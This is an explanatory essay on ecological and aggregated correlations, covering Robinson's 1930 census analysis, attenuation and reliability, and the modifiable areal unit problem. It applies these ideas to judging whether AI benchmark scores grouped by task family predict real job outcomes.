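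Neyman's fictional researcher anticipates this problem and divides both totals by the number of women, but the correlation falls only to about 0.62. The birth rate averages about 7 in counties with few storks per 10,000 women and nearly 12 in counties with many. The researcher concludes that storks somehow influence the birth rate.

Dividing by the number of women fails here because neither total is proportional to it. A line through the data would predict about two storks and ten babies in a county with no women. These fixed amounts make up a larger part of the total in small counties, so small counties have more storks and more babies per woman. *Ratios* identifies this as the condition under which dividing by size misleads. The correlation between the rates appears only if both measures have such a fixed amount, and comparing counties with equal numbers of women avoids it.

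Pass rates usually avoid this error. A category with no tasks has no passes, and if the model is about equally good in small and large categories, the number of passes is roughly proportional to the number of tasks. Hours saved could be less closely tied to the number of tasks. If adopting the model saved 20 hours in every category, regardless of size, dividing by the number of tasks would make small categories look unusually productive. But this alone wouldn't make hours saved per task correlate with the pass rate if the pass rate were unrelated to category size.

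*Dealing with ‘the spectre of "spurious" correlations'* (2022) reports that researchers throughout biology and ecology still make the mistake of correlating ratios that share a term, or a part with its whole, and that random numbers would often produce similarly significant results.

Averages can also depend on group size when a few units have extremely high values. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) describes simulated cities in which every worker's wage is drawn from the same distribution, with many modest wages and a few enormous ones. Average wages still correlated with city size, probably because most small cities have none of the highest earners, while a large city almost always has some. The same could happen with hours saved per task if rare tasks account for most of the savings, because a category with ten tasks would usually contain none of them.

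## How are group-level and per-unit correlations of averages related?

Averages and percentages are already adjusted for the number of units in each group, so they usually avoid the size effect. But the group-level correlation can still be far higher than the per-unit correlation, or have the opposite sign. Robinson found examples of both in the 1930 US census.

### Race, birthplace and illiteracy

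Robinson's figures cover 97 million people aged ten or over. About 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white people. Despite this wide gap, most people in both groups could read, so knowing a person's race didn't help much in predicting whether they could.

He then compared places instead of people. For each of the 48 states, and for each of the Census Bureau's nine divisions of states, he took the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. He did the same with the percentage who were born abroad.

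| Unit of analysis | Black and illiterate: r | R² | Foreign-born and illiterate: r | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.203 | 0.04 | 0.118 | 0.01 |
| 48 states | 0.773 | 0.60 | −0.526 | 0.28 |
| 9 divisions | 0.946 | 0.89 | −0.619 | 0.38 |

Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the US (9.9% against 3.1%), yet places with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants mostly settled where nearly everyone else could read.

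Robinson weighted each division by its population. Without the weights, the correlation would have been 0.944 instead of 0.946, so the high figure for divisions doesn't depend on the most populous ones.

### The two parts of a correlation

Covariance is the numerator of a correlation. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* writes the covariance of grouped units as the covariance between the group averages plus the average covariance within the groups. Averaging the units in each group removes the second part.

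Robinson's identity expresses the same split in correlations. Rearranged to give the per-unit correlation, it is:

r = ηX·ηY·re + √(1 − ηX²)·√(1 − ηY²)·rw

The symbols have these meanings:

- **r** is the per-unit correlation between X and Y over all individuals, ignoring the groups.
- **re** is the ecological correlation, the one between the group averages, with larger groups counting for more.
- **rw** is the within-group correlation, which compares how far individuals lie from their own group's average on X and on Y. Robinson describes it as a weighted average of the correlations in the separate groups, which is the same thing if values are equally spread out in every group.
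- **ηX** (eta) is the standard deviation of the group averages of X divided by the standard deviation of X among individuals. It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if everyone in a group has the same value. **ηY** is the same ratio for Y.

The square of η is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Suppose both η's are 0.3, so that 9% of the variation in each measure is between groups and 91% is within them. If re is 0.95 and rw is 0.13, then:

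r = 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.91 × 0.13 ≈ 0.20

These values are invented, but they produce a gap much like the one in the census. The ecological correlation contributes less than 0.09 to r, which would still be about 0.12 if re were 0 instead of 0.95. If an analyst knows only that re is 0.95 and both η's are 0.3, r could be anywhere from −0.82 to almost 1.

The η's are often low for yes-or-no measures, such as whether a person can read. About 4% of people in Robinson's data were illiterate, which gives a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points among individuals. On his graph, no division has an illiteracy rate above 10%, so the standard deviation among divisions can't be more than about 5 points, and η for illiteracy is at most 0.25. More than 93% of the variation in illiteracy was therefore between people living in the same division, and the correlation of 0.946 among divisions excludes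 all of that variation.

Low η's alone don't create a gap between the group-level and individual correlations. Siegel proves in *Ecological Inference* that if each group is a random sample of the population, the group averages have the same correlation as the individuals, so re, rw and r are all equal and the weights make no difference. A gap appears when whatever sorts people into groups also affects the two measures. In 1930, most Black Americans lived in the South, where schooling was poor, so the differences between divisions combined the effects of race and region.

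Robinson also used the identity to explain why the correlation was higher for divisions than for states. Merging areas brings unlike people together, which lowers both η's. By the identity, re equals r minus the within-group part, all divided by ηX·ηY, so lower η's push re up. Merging also tends to raise rw, which pushes re down, but Robinson judged this effect weaker.

He went too far when he said that the assumption of equal correlations "has no basis in fact". If the two η's are the same, re equals r whenever rw equals r, and random groups meet that condition. His evidence that real groups don't meet it came from areas where people live and may not apply to other kinds of groups.

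### What percentages leave open

One of the tables Robinson printed makes the loss of information easy to see. It gives the numbers for New England, in thousands.

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 4 | 240 | 244 |
| Literate | 72 | 6,386 | 6,458 |
| Total | 76 | 6,626 | 6,702 |

New England's point on the graph uses only the totals at the edges of this table. According to these totals, 1.1% of residents were Black and 3.6% were illiterate. The totals would be the same whether none or all of the 76,000 Black residents were illiterate, but the correlation within New England would be −0.02 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. In fact, 4,000 were illiterate, and the correlation was about 0.01.

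The totals do set some limits. *“Ecological” Inference* (Shively, 1969) reviews a method by Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis that finds the highest and lowest possible rates for each group. In New England, the illiteracy rate among white residents had to be between 2.5% and 3.7%, because they were almost the entire population. For Black residents, the limits were 0% and 100%, so the method did not narrow the range at all.

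Robinson printed the same table for three other divisions: the Middle Atlantic, East North Central and Pacific. The correlations within them work out to between 0.002 and 0.036. So in four of the nine divisions, race and illiteracy were almost unrelated among individuals, even though the nine pairs of percentages lie close to a straight line.

### Earlier warnings

Robinson credited Gehlke and Biehl with noticing the problem before him. In 1934 they reported that correlations between census figures tended to grow with the size of the areas. They had compared juvenile delinquency with rents while merging small areas into larger ones. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* gives results for two of their series. In one, the correlation strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763. In the other, it first weakened and then strengthened to −0.621, so merging areas doesn't always strengthen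 the correlation at every step.

The psychologist E. L. Thorndike made the argument about individuals in 1939, eleven years before Robinson. He invented data for a city with twelve districts, giving each person's IQ and the number of rooms per person in their home. *The ecological fallacy* recomputes his correlations between the two, which are 0 within every district, 0.45 for everyone in the city and 0.91 for the district averages.

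Robinson's identity fits these figures well. With rw at 0, only the first term of the formula remains. Thorndike made his districts very different from one another, so the product of the two η's is about 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.91 is about 0.45.

The 0.45 is a correct correlation between individuals, but it comes entirely from differences between districts. If we picked two people from anywhere in the city, the one with the higher IQ would probably have more room at home, but IQ wouldn't help us predict who had more room if both came from the same district. A per-unit correlation can therefore mislead in much the same way as an ecological one, since it needn't hold inside any of the groups.

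A group can also consist of repeated measurements of one person. In *Individuals are not small groups, II*, Kurz (2019) simulates an example by the methodologist Ellen Hamaker, in which 50 people each take 50 typing tests. People who type faster make fewer mistakes because they have practiced more, and the correlation between speed and mistakes across people is about −0.70. But each person makes more mistakes when typing faster, and the correlations within people cluster around 0.3. Kurz traces the name "ecological fallacy" to a 1958 article by the sociologist Hanan Selvin.

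### The reanalysis of Robinson's data

According to *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods*, Robinson's article helped cause a near-collapse of research on group data, at a time when surveys were starting to offer a good alternative.

In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) returned to the 1930 census to study what the individual correlation did not show. They used a multilevel model, which estimated how a person's chance of being illiterate depended on their race, their birthplace and the state where they lived. For each state, they recorded whether the law required segregated schools, as "Jim Crow" laws did across the South.

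Illiteracy varied substantially between states, and differences in residents' race and birthplace couldn't explain this variation. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the links between illiteracy and a person's race or birthplace weakened considerably. Illiteracy was much more common in states with segregation laws. Harvard Medical School reports that this was true of both white and Black residents, but the effect was stronger for Black residents.

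Robinson's own tables also suggest that the link between race and illiteracy depended on place. In the four divisions he printed, 4.1% of Black residents were illiterate. In the other five, which include the whole South, the rate was 19.2%, calculated by subtracting the four printed divisions from the national figures. The individual-level correlation of 0.203 is an average over places where race made almost no difference to literacy and places where it made a large difference. Subramanian and colleagues use the term "individualistic fallacy" for treating such a correlation as a fact about individuals regardless of where they lived.

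They accept Robinson's arithmetic, which Subramanian called "flawless", but object to the conclusion that only individual data are worth analysing. They also point out that the census volume gave illiteracy by race for each state two pages after the table Robinson used.

The effect of the laws is less certain. States that segregated their schools were also poorer and more rural, and a comparison of states in a single year can't fully separate these influences. But the state mattered as well as the person, whether or not the laws were the reason.

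### Questions about groups

A few months later, the sociologist Herbert Menzel replied to Robinson in the same journal that relations between areas can be of interest in themselves. For example, a government deciding where to build schools needs to know which states have high illiteracy and what else those states have in common.

Some causes exist only at the level of the group. *Ecologic Studies in Epidemiology* (Morgenstern, 1995) separates measures that summarise a group's members, such as the percentage who can't read, from environmental measures, such as air pollution, and "global" measures, such as whether a law exists. Everyone in a state lives under the same laws, so comparing people within one state at one time can't show a law's effect.

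This defence works only if the conclusion is also about groups. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* gives the example of asbestos, which can cause disease only in people who have come into contact with it. A correlation between a neighbourhood's asbestos and its rate of disease is useful evidence about that risk, but it doesn't show whether the people who fell ill were the ones who breathed in the asbestos.

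### When group data reveal the individual relation

Under some conditions, researchers can learn about individuals from group averages. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh stated the main one in 1978. Suppose that a person's outcome y depends on that person's own x and also on the average x in the person's group, written x̄:

y = a + b·x + c·x̄ + error

Here b is the effect of a person's own x, c is the effect of the group's average, and a is a constant. Averaging the equation over everyone in a group, and assuming that the errors cancel out, gives:

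ȳ = a + (b + c)·x̄

A line fitted to the group averages therefore has a slope of b + c. This slope matches the individual slope only if c is 0, which means the group's average makes no difference once we know the person's own value.

Harvard Medical School describes Firebaugh's example of a failure, the 1968 presidential election. George Wallace, a segregationist, won a larger share of the vote in regions with more Black residents, although surveys showed that Black people were less likely to vote for him. White people must have been more likely to support him where more of their neighbours were Black. In the equation, b is negative, but c is positive and large enough to outweigh it.

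The statistician Leo Goodman had proposed a similar method for yes-or-no measures in the 1950s. If the illiteracy rate among Black residents is the same in every area, and so is the rate among white residents, then an area's overall rate depends only on the mix of the two groups. A researcher can fit a line that predicts an area's illiteracy rate from its percentage of Black residents. The line's value at 0% estimates the rate among white residents, and its value at 100% estimates the rate among Black residents. The method still works if the two groups' rates vary somewhat from area to area, as long as they don't rise or fall with the percentage of Black residents.

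Robinson's tables allow a rough test of Goodman's method. Combining his four printed divisions gives an area in which 3.2% of residents were Black and 2.7% were illiterate. In the other five divisions together, the figures were 17.9% and 5.8%. The line through the two points gives illiteracy rates of 2.0% for white people and 23.0% for Black people, compared with true rates of 2.7% and 16.3%. The method exaggerates the gap because Black illiteracy was much higher in the area where more Black people lived, which breaks Goodman's condition. Even so, the estimated rates imply an individual correlation of about 0.31, which is far closer to the true 0.203 than the correlation of 0.946 across divisions is.

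The method fails for immigrants. Illiteracy fell as the percentage of immigrants rose, and a line fitted to the nine divisions would give an all-immigrant division an illiteracy rate below zero. Shively suspects that impossible results like this usually come from a broken assumption rather than ordinary estimation error. Setting the estimate to zero would only hide the problem.

A plausible result like the 23.0% is harder to judge because nothing about it looks wrong. Burstein (1978), in *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients*, found that Firebaugh's rule predicted the error caused by a known way of grouping slightly better than a rival method did. But both methods need individual data, which a researcher with only group averages doesn't have.

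The same group data may also fit a different account, the "neighbourhood model", in which rates vary between areas but not between races within an area. This was nearly true of the Middle Atlantic division, where 3.7% of Black residents and 3.5% of white residents were illiterate. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues, against the usual view, that a more general form of Goodman's regression can distinguish the two accounts. Steel, Tranmer and Holt, in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*, instead adjust the regression for characteristics that set the groups apart. Both approaches require the researcher to know which differences matter and to have data on them.

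Firebaugh's condition is also about slopes. Even if it holds, averaging out noise can make the correlation much higher for groups than for individual units. Abel and Waugh (1966), in *Relationships Between Group Averages and Individual Observations*, warned that grouping can substantially change both slopes and correlations, but especially correlations. In a comment under Gelman's post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, one of the researchers wrote that, under the assumptions of Lupia and McCue (1990), once a voting district has more than about 200 voters, the correlation between a group's size and a candidate's vote is almost always greater than the actual difference in support between the two groups of voters.

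### Task families in place of states

In a benchmark, task families correspond to states and items to persons. Suppose a model passes half of all items, and workers accept its output on half of the matching jobs. Each measure then has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points among items. If pass rates and acceptance rates both have a standard deviation of 15 points among families, both η's are 0.3.

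If the two rates correlate at 0.95 across families, but passing an item is unrelated to acceptance within a family, the per-item correlation is 0.09 × 0.95, or about 0.09. Pass rates then account for 90% of the variation in acceptance rates across families, but whether an item passes accounts for less than 1% of the variation in acceptance across items.

Families are much smaller than the states in Robinson's data, which had about two million people each. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families, or about three per family. If the tasks were sorted into families at random, about 34% of the variation would still be between families on average, which corresponds to an η of about 0.59. A high η in a suite like this may be partly due to chance, and doesn't by itself show that the families are different kinds of work.

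Even with results for every item, the correlation still needs to be checked within families. As in Thorndike's city, a correlation of 0.45 between item results and acceptance at work could arise entirely because some families are easier than others, both on the benchmark and at work. In that case, someone with two contracts to review from the same family would have no reason to expect the model to do better on the one that resembles an item it passed.

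## When is the stronger group-level correlation the right one?

A single pass or fail is weak evidence of how good a model is at a kind of work, since a model that gets 60% of contract reviews right still fails two in five. When an analyst correlates single passes with single outcomes at work, chance affects both measures and can hide a strong relation between them. The per-unit correlation is then too low, and averaging over many units gives a more accurate figure.

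The best defence of group-level correlations is that averaging reduces the noise in single results. But either noise or a weak relation can produce a low correlation between single results, so this defence works only if the analyst knows how noisy those results are.

### Reliability and attenuation

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the things it measures, with random error making up the rest:

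reliability = Var(true values) / (Var(true values) + Var(errors))

It is also the correlation we would expect between two independent measurements of the same things.

Suppose an analyst uses one item from each task family to measure how good a model is at that family. The model's pass rates average 50% across families, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Single results, each 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 50 points. The reliability of a single result is the ratio of the two variances, 16²/50², or about 0.1.

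Random error weakens correlations, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If the errors in X and Y are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The errors enlarge the standard deviations at the bottom of the correlation but add nothing to the covariance at the top.

Averaging m measurements of the same thing leaves the variance of the true values unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by m. If R is the reliability of one measurement, this gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

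reliability of the average = m·R / (1 + (m − 1)·R)

The table applies the two formulas to families whose single results have a reliability of 0.1, both for the benchmark items and for the outcomes at work.

| Results averaged per family | Reliability | R² if the true r is 0.9 | R² if the true r is 0.3 | R² if the true r is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0 |
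| 100 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0 |

If the true correlation is 0.9, averaging 100 results raises R² from about 0.008 to 0.68. Averaging more results can raise it further, but not above 0.81, the square of 0.9. If the two measures are unrelated, averaging doesn't create a relation.

An analyst can also use the attenuation formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. An observed 0.09 becomes 0.9 if both reliabilities are 0.1, 0.45 if they are 0.2, and an impossible 1.8 if they are 0.05. A small mistake about reliability can therefore make a moderate relation look nearly perfect. The formula also fails if the two measures share errors. For example, if the same lenient grader judges a model's test answers and its work in some families, the leniency raises both averages, and adding more items won't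 remove it.

### Luck and lasting differences between tasks

These formulas count any difference between an item and its family's average as error. Some of that difference is luck, since a model may pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. But some items are also harder than others for a particular model, and that doesn't change when the model tries again.

A model that passes six of the ten items in a family might have a 60% chance of passing each one, or it might always pass those six and always fail the other four. We can't tell which from one attempt per item, but we can from repeated attempts. This is one benefit of METR's practice of running each task about eight times. If one attempt has a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of the model's chance of passing that particular task, the average of eight attempts has a reliability of 0.89.

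Suppose an analyst averages repeated attempts at each task and has similarly reliable outcomes for matching jobs. If the correlation across tasks rises a lot, noise had been masking a relation between task scores and job outcomes. If it stays low, the relation is weak at the task level. A high correlation between family averages may still be correct in that case, but it doesn't show that the lower figure is wrong, because it describes families rather than individual tasks.

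Averaging also helps only if the families differ from one another. If items are grouped into families at random, averaging cancels out the true differences between items along with the noise.

### Averaging people's behaviour

Psychologists argued about the same problem for years. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that measures of personality rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation, and many took this as evidence that stable traits hardly exist.

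Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are poor measures of how a person generally behaves. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational*, he showed for several kinds of responses that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions. *The Person-Situation Debate*, from a W. W. Norton personality textbook, explains that people are sometimes a little more assertive than usual and sometimes a little less, and that these variations tend to cancel out. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if someone's behaviour on one day correlates at only 0.2 with their behaviour on another, averages over two separate fortnights should correlate at about 0.78.

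In 1983, J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley collected further examples. One was a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty and helpfulness of thousands of American schoolchildren. Pairs of helpfulness tests correlated at about 0.20 on average, but a combined score from five such tests correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates.

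These figures fit the formulas. Five tests that correlate with one another at 0.20 have a combined reliability of 0.56. If the combined score correlates with reputation at 0.61, a single test should correlate with it at about 0.37, so combining the tests raises R² from 0.13 to 0.37. The number of tests was the same for every child, so the size effect did not contribute to the increase.

Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging over occasions makes the measure of each behaviour more stable, but doesn't make different behaviours correlate strongly with each other. They observed many forms of conscientiousness in college students, such as punctuality and the neatness of their notes. Even after they averaged repeated observations, the different forms correlated at only about 0.13. If the same is true of benchmarks, a hundred contract reviews will precisely measure how well a model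 reviews contracts, but won't necessarily predict how well it negotiates them.

### Investment by eight companies

Economists had a similar dispute about whether to study single companies or whole economies. In *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?* (1960), Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued that totals are sometimes easier to explain than their parts. They fitted equations for eight large American corporations separately and for the eight combined (Kleiber and Zeileis, *The Grunfeld Data at 50*, 2010). Grunfeld's data covered investment, market value and capital stock from 1935 to 1954.

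They did not simply compare a company's R² with the R² for the total. Anim-Appiah (1972), in *Aggregate Versus Disaggregate Acreage Supply Response Models for Prairie Wheat and Barley*, sets out their test. One method predicts each company's investment from its own equation and adds up the predictions. The other predicts total investment directly from the totals. Each method then gets an R² for the same total:

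R² = 1 − Var(errors in predicting the total) / Var(total)

This comparison is fairer because errors in the company predictions can cancel out when an analyst adds the predictions up. Poor predictions for single companies can therefore still produce a good prediction for all eight combined.

In theory, predicting from the totals shouldn't win. Let e be the error in a company's equation, b the effect of that company's market value on its investment, and v the part of its market value that the total for all companies can't predict. Then:

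error of the aggregate equation = sum of e + sum of b·v

The second sum appears because some companies may respond more strongly than others to a gain in value, and the total doesn't show which companies gained. If the company equations are correct, this sum can only add to the variance of the errors. Yet in two cases the aggregate equation explained more, as Zellner (2009) notes in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, a reply to Grunfeld and Griliches.

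Their explanation was that the company equations were incomplete. A company's investment depends partly on the outlook for its whole industry, which its own figures may hardly reflect. The aggregate equation leaves out company details but captures more of these shared conditions. Similarly, a model's average over a family of items might reflect a general skill that its result on any one item barely reveals.

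Critics reasonably answered that if shared conditions matter, an economist can add them to the company equations and keep the detailed data. Zellner quotes Guy Orcutt and Alice Rivlin, who thought it obvious that detailed data contain more information than their totals. *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) defends using detailed data even when the units behave differently.

Kleiber and Zeileis found that the totals printed in Grunfeld's thesis, the source of the best-known data set, don't match the sums of his figures for the eight companies. They also couldn't reproduce his aggregate regression. This weakens one of the main examples supporting the argument about shared conditions, but it doesn't refute the argument.

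Later results vary. Anim-Appiah studied how much land farmers on the Canadian Prairies planted with wheat and barley. Separate equations for each crop district explained the total area no better than a single equation did. For barley, equations at the intermediate level of provinces predicted best. *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models* compares single and separate equations for employment in 40 British industries. A single equation did slightly better for manufacturing, but separate equations did much better for the whole economy, perhaps because manufacturers resemble one another more than they resemble banks or farms.

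An aggregate equation may predict the total well but have the wrong slopes for the units that make it up. In Anim-Appiah's wheat equations, aggregation and sampling error together accounted for less than 10% of some slope estimates and about 200% of others, which is enough to reverse a slope's sign.

### When averaging is worth it

Welsch and Kuh (1974), in *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data*, give a more limited defence of aggregates. If a researcher can get data on only a few companies, estimates from the total for all companies may be more precise than estimates from those few. This works best when the companies' explanatory measures rise and fall together, because their movements add up in the total while unrelated errors cancel. A researcher who has data on nearly all the companies gains little by using the total instead.

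They also warn that the benefit shrinks when a few large units dominate the total. The same applies to weighted benchmark scores. If one item in a family of 100 has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average of four items. If single items have a reliability of 0.1, the weighted score has a reliability of 0.31, compared with 0.92 for equal weights.

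### Telling noise averaging from other causes

The size effect can produce the same rise in R² as noise averaging. Suppose single results on two pass-or-fail measures correlate at 0.09, this time because the relation really is weak, and half the results on each measure are passes. If group sizes average 100 results with a standard deviation of 20.5, the formula for totals gives an R² of 0.68, the same as in the earlier example, where the true correlation was 0.9.

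Dividing by the number of results distinguishes the two cases. The R² of the averages is still 0.68 in the first case but falls back to about 0.008 in the second.

Another test is to draw the same number of results at random from every group and see how R² changes as that number grows. If the correlation is stronger because averaging reduces noise, R² should rise as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. In the example, it would be about 0.22 with 10 results per group, 0.58 with 50 and 0.68 with 100, and would then level off. If the correlation is stronger because the groups differ in size, R² would stay near 0.008, since this test makes all groups the same size.

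Passing both tests rules out the size effect, but doesn't show that the same relation holds inside the groups. Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, gives an extreme example from American manufacturing. Past growth explained only 2% to 4% of the variation in research intensity (research relative to output) among firms in the same industry, but 99% of the variation across the averages of four industries. Even with so few points, unrelated measures would fit this closely only about once in 200 tries.

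The slopes help explain the gap between the correlations. The slope was between 2 and 6 within industries but about 107 across them. Fast-growing industries did far more research, but a firm that outgrew its competitors did only slightly more than they did. Noise in research intensity would lower the correlation among firms without changing the slope on average. Noise in the growth figures would flatten the slope, but could reduce it from 107 to about 4 only if the figures' reliability within industries were below 0.04. Pakes instead attributes the gap mainly to a factor that all firms in an industry share and that is correlated with the industry's growth.

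### Matching the level to the decision

The right level depends on the purpose. As W. W. Norton's textbook points out, someone choosing a roommate or an employee usually wants to know how that person will behave in general, not on one particular afternoon.

A company choosing a model for a whole category of work needs the group-level figure, because it will send the model many jobs and cares how many turn out well. If family averages over 100 results have an R² of 0.68 with acceptance rates, they are useful for that decision, even if the R² for single items is only 0.008. To choose between two models, the company also needs to know that the relation holds between models within the category, not only between categories.

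For a single contract, the per-unit correlation is the relevant one. The family average predicts whether a job will be accepted better than one matching item does, but still poorly. In the same example, the average over 100 items has an R² of only about 0.07 with the acceptance of a single job. Even in a family with a 66% acceptance rate, well above the 50% average, people reject about one job in three.

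A company may also need the per-unit figure if one failure can cost more than many successes bring in. The average acceptance rate is a good guide when each bad result wastes only an hour, but a poor one when a single bad contract in 100 could bankrupt the company, because the 99 good ones wouldn't make up for the loss.

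## How much depends on how the groups are drawn?

An analyst who has good reasons to compare categories of work instead of single jobs still has to decide how many categories to use and which jobs belong in each. Either choice can change the correlation, even though every job's score and outcome stay the same. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem because they encountered it when combining small areas into larger ones.

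*The Modifiable Areal Unit Phenomenon* (Manley, 2006) distinguishes two effects. The scale effect is the change in a result as the units become fewer and larger. The zonation effect is the change when the number of units stays the same but their boundaries move. Both can occur with averages and percentages, so dividing by the number of units doesn't remove them, although it usually removes the size effect.

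Gehlke and Biehl noticed the scale effect in 1934. The best-known early example comes from Yule and Maurice Kendall, who correlated crop yields across counties in 1950 and then merged the counties into larger and larger areas. According to Manley, their correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.99. Yule and Kendall pointed out that farmers can't grow wheat and potatoes on the same ground at the same time, so comparing the two requires an area that contains both, and that area has no set size. They concluded that their results held only "for the specified units chosen for the work".

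An analyst who uses categories to match benchmark items with real jobs has the same freedom over their size.

### Ninety-nine counties in Iowa

Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor gave the problem its name in 1979. For each of Iowa's 99 counties, they took the Republican share of the vote and the share of residents over 65. They then combined the counties into six groups in several ways, with these results:

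| Units | r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 99 counties | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 6 congressional districts | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 6 districts proposed by Republicans | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 6 districts proposed by Democrats | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 6 functional regions | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 6 urban and rural types | 0.86 | 0.74 |

All five groupings have six units, so the differences between them come from the boundaries alone. Openshaw and Taylor also looked for the range of correlations that other groupings could produce. Even with 72 zones, which leaves most counties unmerged, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927. Manley objects that they never checked whether such extreme groupings were realistic, since real districts have to meet limits on shape and population.

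An April 2026 reanalysis of Iowa grouped counties without searching for extremes. A program picked a few counties at random as starting points and kept adding random neighbours to them until it had assigned every county. It did this 1,000 times for each number of zones. For comparison, it also grouped counties at random, regardless of location.

| Number of groups | Neighbouring counties: mean r | Range | Random counties: mean r | Range |
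|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.590 | −0.363 to 0.990 | 0.670 | −0.594 to 0.985 |
| 12 | 0.451 | −0.184 to 0.842 | 0.619 | −0.110 to 0.925 |
| 24 | 0.349 | −0.015 to 0.732 | 0.516 | 0.032 to 0.842 |
| 48 | 0.285 | 0.044 to 0.501 | 0.355 | 0.068 to 0.601 |
| 98 | 0.221 | 0.183 to 0.253 | 0.222 | 0.184 to 0.263 |

The correlation across the 99 counties was 0.22 in this version, which counted residents over 60 and used different data sources. With six zones, the correlation could be anything from moderately negative to nearly perfect and positive, depending on the grouping. With 72 zones of neighbouring counties, it ranged from 0.103 to 0.409, a far narrower range than Openshaw and Taylor's. Extreme groupings are evidently rare, but someone who looks for them can find them.

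The reanalysis also gives a correlation of 0.819 across congressional districts. This figure is rough because the code assigns each county to every district it touches and so counts some border counties more than once.

Neither version of the experiment showed a clear relation between the correlation and how much of the variation between counties disappears when they are merged. Two groupings that lose equal amounts of variation can have very different correlations, because the correlation also depends on which counties are merged together.

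### Why random groups raised the correlation

In Iowa, the mean correlation for random groups rose from 0.22 to 0.67. This is puzzling, because Siegel's proof implies that random grouping should leave the correlation about the same on average. Simulations in *Investigating the ecological fallacy through sampling distributions constructed from finite populations* (2024) agree with the proof, since correlations from averages of two, three or four random scores closely followed the distribution expected for single scores.

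The likely cause is population, although the reanalysis doesn't test this. Its program added up the votes and residents in each group before calculating percentages, so populous counties had more influence. If a group contains one county of 200,000 people and fifteen of 15,000 each, the large county has 47% of the population. With random groups, a county's influence on the result grows roughly with the square of its population, so a county ten times as populous has about a hundred times the influence. If Iowa's few populous counties were both younger and less Republican than the rest, the groups containing them would tend to be low on both measures.

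The gradual rise fits this explanation. With 98 groups, nearly every county is still in a group by itself and counts equally. As the groups grow, the populous counties increasingly dominate them.

Openshaw and Taylor's results are also consistent with this explanation. They took simple averages of the county percentages, and *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* reports that their correlations cluster at or near the original value. That paper's own simulation also used simple averages, with artificial data on a map of Iowa's counties. In one example, the correlation was 0.35 across counties and averaged 0.22 when the counties were grouped into ten zones, although individual groupings ranged from −0.76 to 0.90. Repeating the 2026 analysis with simple averages would settle the question. If population is the cause, the mean correlation for six random groups should drop to about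 0.2.

A district's percentages should be calculated from its total votes and residents. But if the county correlation counts every county equally, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole rise in the district correlation to grouping, because the change in weighting may account for some of it. An analyst can make the same mistake by weighting tasks by how often people request them when averaging within categories, but counting every task once in the per-unit correlation.

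### Sorting units by their values

Groups needn't be random or geographical. In 1964, Hubert Blalock compared four ways of grouping areas, using the percentage of residents who were not white (X) and the income gap between white and non-white residents (Y). Manley reprints his correlations:

| Grouping method | Ungrouped | 75 groups | 30 groups | 15 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
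| Similar X | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Similar Y | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Nearby areas | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Grouping areas at random did not steadily raise the correlation. Sorting them by either measure before grouping pushed it up to 0.95. Grouping nearby areas had a similar but weaker effect, because neighbouring areas tend to be alike.

Sorting by X keeps nearly all the variation in X while averaging away the variation in Y that X doesn't explain. If each group has m units with almost the same X, and the relation is a straight line, then:

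group-level R² ≈ r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/m)

Suppose the per-unit R² is 0.09. If the units are sorted by X and then split into groups of 100, the group-level R² is about 0.91. If groups of the same size are drawn at random, the group-level R² stays at about 0.09, apart from chance variation.

Sorting by X keeps the slope correct, so a chart of the groups can fairly show the average trend. Sorting by Y also gives an R² of about 0.91, but it makes the slope of Y on X about ten times too steep. An analyst groups by X when they sort tasks into bands by difficulty and then correlate difficulty with success across the bands. Sorting jobs into "high-value" and "low-value" categories by the time they saved is grouping by Y, and would greatly exaggerate how much time a higher score saves.

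### How often published results depend on the unit

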